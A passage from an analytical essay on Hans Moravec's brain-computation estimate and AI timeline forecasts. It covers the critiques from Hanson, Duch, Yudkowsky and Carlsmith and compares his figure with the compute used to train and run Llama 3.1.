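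Moravec replied that AI had never been able to afford supercomputers, except in a few areas such as chess. He said that concentrating all the equipment in 1 percent of the laboratories would have given each of them a hundred times the power, equal to only about seven years of hardware progress, and that the political backlash would probably have cut the field's funding by 90 percent. Hanson pointed out that, by Moravec's logic, concentrating the equipment would be a gain even with that cut.

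Moravec then modeled the trade-off between the number of researchers and the computing power each one has. He assumed that a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 per year, that the price of computing halves every year, and that full AI requires 100 million MIPS. If each of 1,000 researchers has one computer, their machines become fast enough in year 20. With 500 researchers and twice the computing power each, they get there in year 19, and with 125 researchers and eight times the power, in year 17. Ten researchers with machines costing $10 million per year would have enough computing power in year 14. Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because discovery depends partly on luck and a smaller group has fewer chances to get lucky.

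Hanson answered that the model was incomplete without the number of trials needed, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. If adding people never made research less efficient, the best plan would be to stop work and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap. The model shows why Moravec expected to gain more by waiting than by spending. But he assumed that researchers would finish their discoveries as soon as computers were fast enough, so the model doesn't show that hardware was the main obstacle.

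Hanson also questioned Moravec's choice of examples, which came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many researchers had avoided those fields because they considered them limited by computing speed, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew. Progress in the fields Moravec chose would naturally follow the speed of computers, but that is little evidence about progress on the other problems.

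Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". When Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up the acquisition of this knowledge, Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases. He still thought computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under 1998 conditions.

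Włodzisław Duch, a researcher in computational intelligence, raised a similar objection in the same exchange. He recalled that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its computers would perform, and that the project achieved little. He wrote that speed and the right structure were both necessary. Moravec replied that a mouse cannot achieve human intelligence, although its brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that AI researchers' computers had fallen short by a factor of a hundred million.

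This reply makes a strong case that too little computing power can prevent intelligence. But Duch had not denied that, and the comparison doesn't show how long it would take to find the right structure once the power is available.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky generalized the problem of timing in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which is partly an invented conversation between himself and Moravec set in 1988. Yudkowsky says that the date of human-level AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about intelligence and algorithms, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the first from a graph, but the second is much harder to measure, and "we know almost nothing" about the third.

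On this view, the computing power needed for AI falls as researchers learn more. The imaginary Yudkowsky is confident that someone who understood intelligence well could build a mind equal to a human's with fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons are slow, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a computer could do one after another with less total work. They are also noisy, and it takes more work to do a precise calculation with noisy components than a noisy calculation with precise ones.

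Beating the world chess champion in 1997 took 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second. Twelve years later, a phone was winning chess tournaments with a ten-thousandth of that. Even someone who had known in 1960 exactly how fast computers would become could not have predicted when either event would happen without also knowing how chess programs would improve.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with enough power for human-level AI, but in the heading of the relevant section he predicted human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028. The imaginary Moravec, who forecasts human-level AI for about 2010, therefore misrepresents the real one. The real Moravec thought it unlikely that anyone would use a rare and expensive supercomputer to imitate a person, "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", and he expected AI to need machines that cost about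 $1,000. He was even more cautious in 1999. According to the subtitle of *Rise of the Robots*, robots with 10^14 instructions per second would begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, some 20 years after he expected the hardware to be cheap.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* also says that supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second in 2008, but Virginia Tech's cluster had reached that speed by 2004. Neither mistake affects the main objection. Moravec needed to estimate how long the software would take after the hardware arrived, and his 20-year gap did not come from the retina.

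### Running a system and training it

Carlsmith puts the objection in partly measurable terms by distinguishing the computing power needed to run a system from the computation needed to train it. Training adjusts the system's connections over many examples until it performs well, which requires running the system again and again. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games of Go against itself during training. Carlsmith describes training as a way to turn computation and data into software that nobody would otherwise know how to write.

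Moravec's 10^14 figure is for running an AI system, not training it. A question for him on Gwern's page, drafted by the AI model GPT-5.5 Pro, makes this point. Moravec did discuss training in 1998, when he predicted that large computers at a factory, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of those in robots, would learn from large sets of examples. Their owners would then copy the results into many robots with modest processors. Companies now distribute trained AI systems in much the same way.

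But his factor of 1,000 was too small. Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of its Llama 3.1 language model in 2024. The table shows how long that training would take on different machines running continuously at full speed.

| Machine | Operations per second | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|
| One brain, by Moravec's estimate | 10^14 | 12,000 years |
| Moravec's factory computer, 1,000 times as fast | 10^17 | 12 years |
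| 100,000 times as fast as the brain | 10^19 | 44 days |

Running the trained model takes far less computation than training it. The model has 405 billion adjustable parameters and uses about two operations on each to produce a word or part of a word, for a total of roughly 8 × 10^11 operations. A machine with 10^14 operations per second could therefore produce about 120 words or parts of words per second, much faster than anyone talks. The graphics card from 2025 is fast enough to do this but has too little memory, because the parameters would fill 405 gigabytes even at one byte each. Moravec's machine, with 100,000 gigabytes of memory, could have held almost 250 copies of the model.

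A person also learns with far less computation than Meta used. In thirty years (about 10^9 seconds), a brain running at 10^14 instructions per second would carry out 10^23 instructions, about 1/400 of Meta's total. This comparison leaves out whatever evolution contributed to the brain before birth. Still, it shows that even a perfect estimate of the brain's speed is little help in predicting how much computation engineers need to create a system of similar ability.

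It also partly answers Hanson's question about knowledge. Programmers did not have to enter terabytes of facts by hand, because language models acquire much of their knowledge through training. Fields that had seemed limited by knowledge therefore turned out to depend on computing power too, along with data and a method of learning from it. According to *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Moravec said in an interview that AI was broadly on the course he had predicted. But he admitted that he had expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules with specific functions, and had not foreseen that neural networks would develop their abilities from data or pass the Turing test so soon.

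### What a cheap 10^14 machine can test

The arrival of these machines confirms Moravec's forecast of prices. He based it on the history of computers, so it would have come true on the same date even if the brain needed a hundred times as much computing power or a hundredth as much. His estimate of the brain's computing power affected only which point on the price curve he called human, and even a large error in that estimate changes the date for human-level hardware fairly little. If computing power doubles every 20 months, that hardware becomes affordable five or six years earlier if the brain needs 10^13 instructions per second instead of 10^14, and 11 years later if it needs 10^16.

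To test the estimate itself, researchers would have to measure the computing power used by a program that does everything a human brain does. If the program ran on 10^14 operations per second, Moravec's figure would be enough, even if his reasoning about the retina was faulty. If it ran on 10^12, his figure would be enough but far above the minimum. If it needed 10^17, the test would not show whether his figure is enough, because a more efficient program might need only a thousandth of that, just as the phone that played chess needed only a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's computing power.
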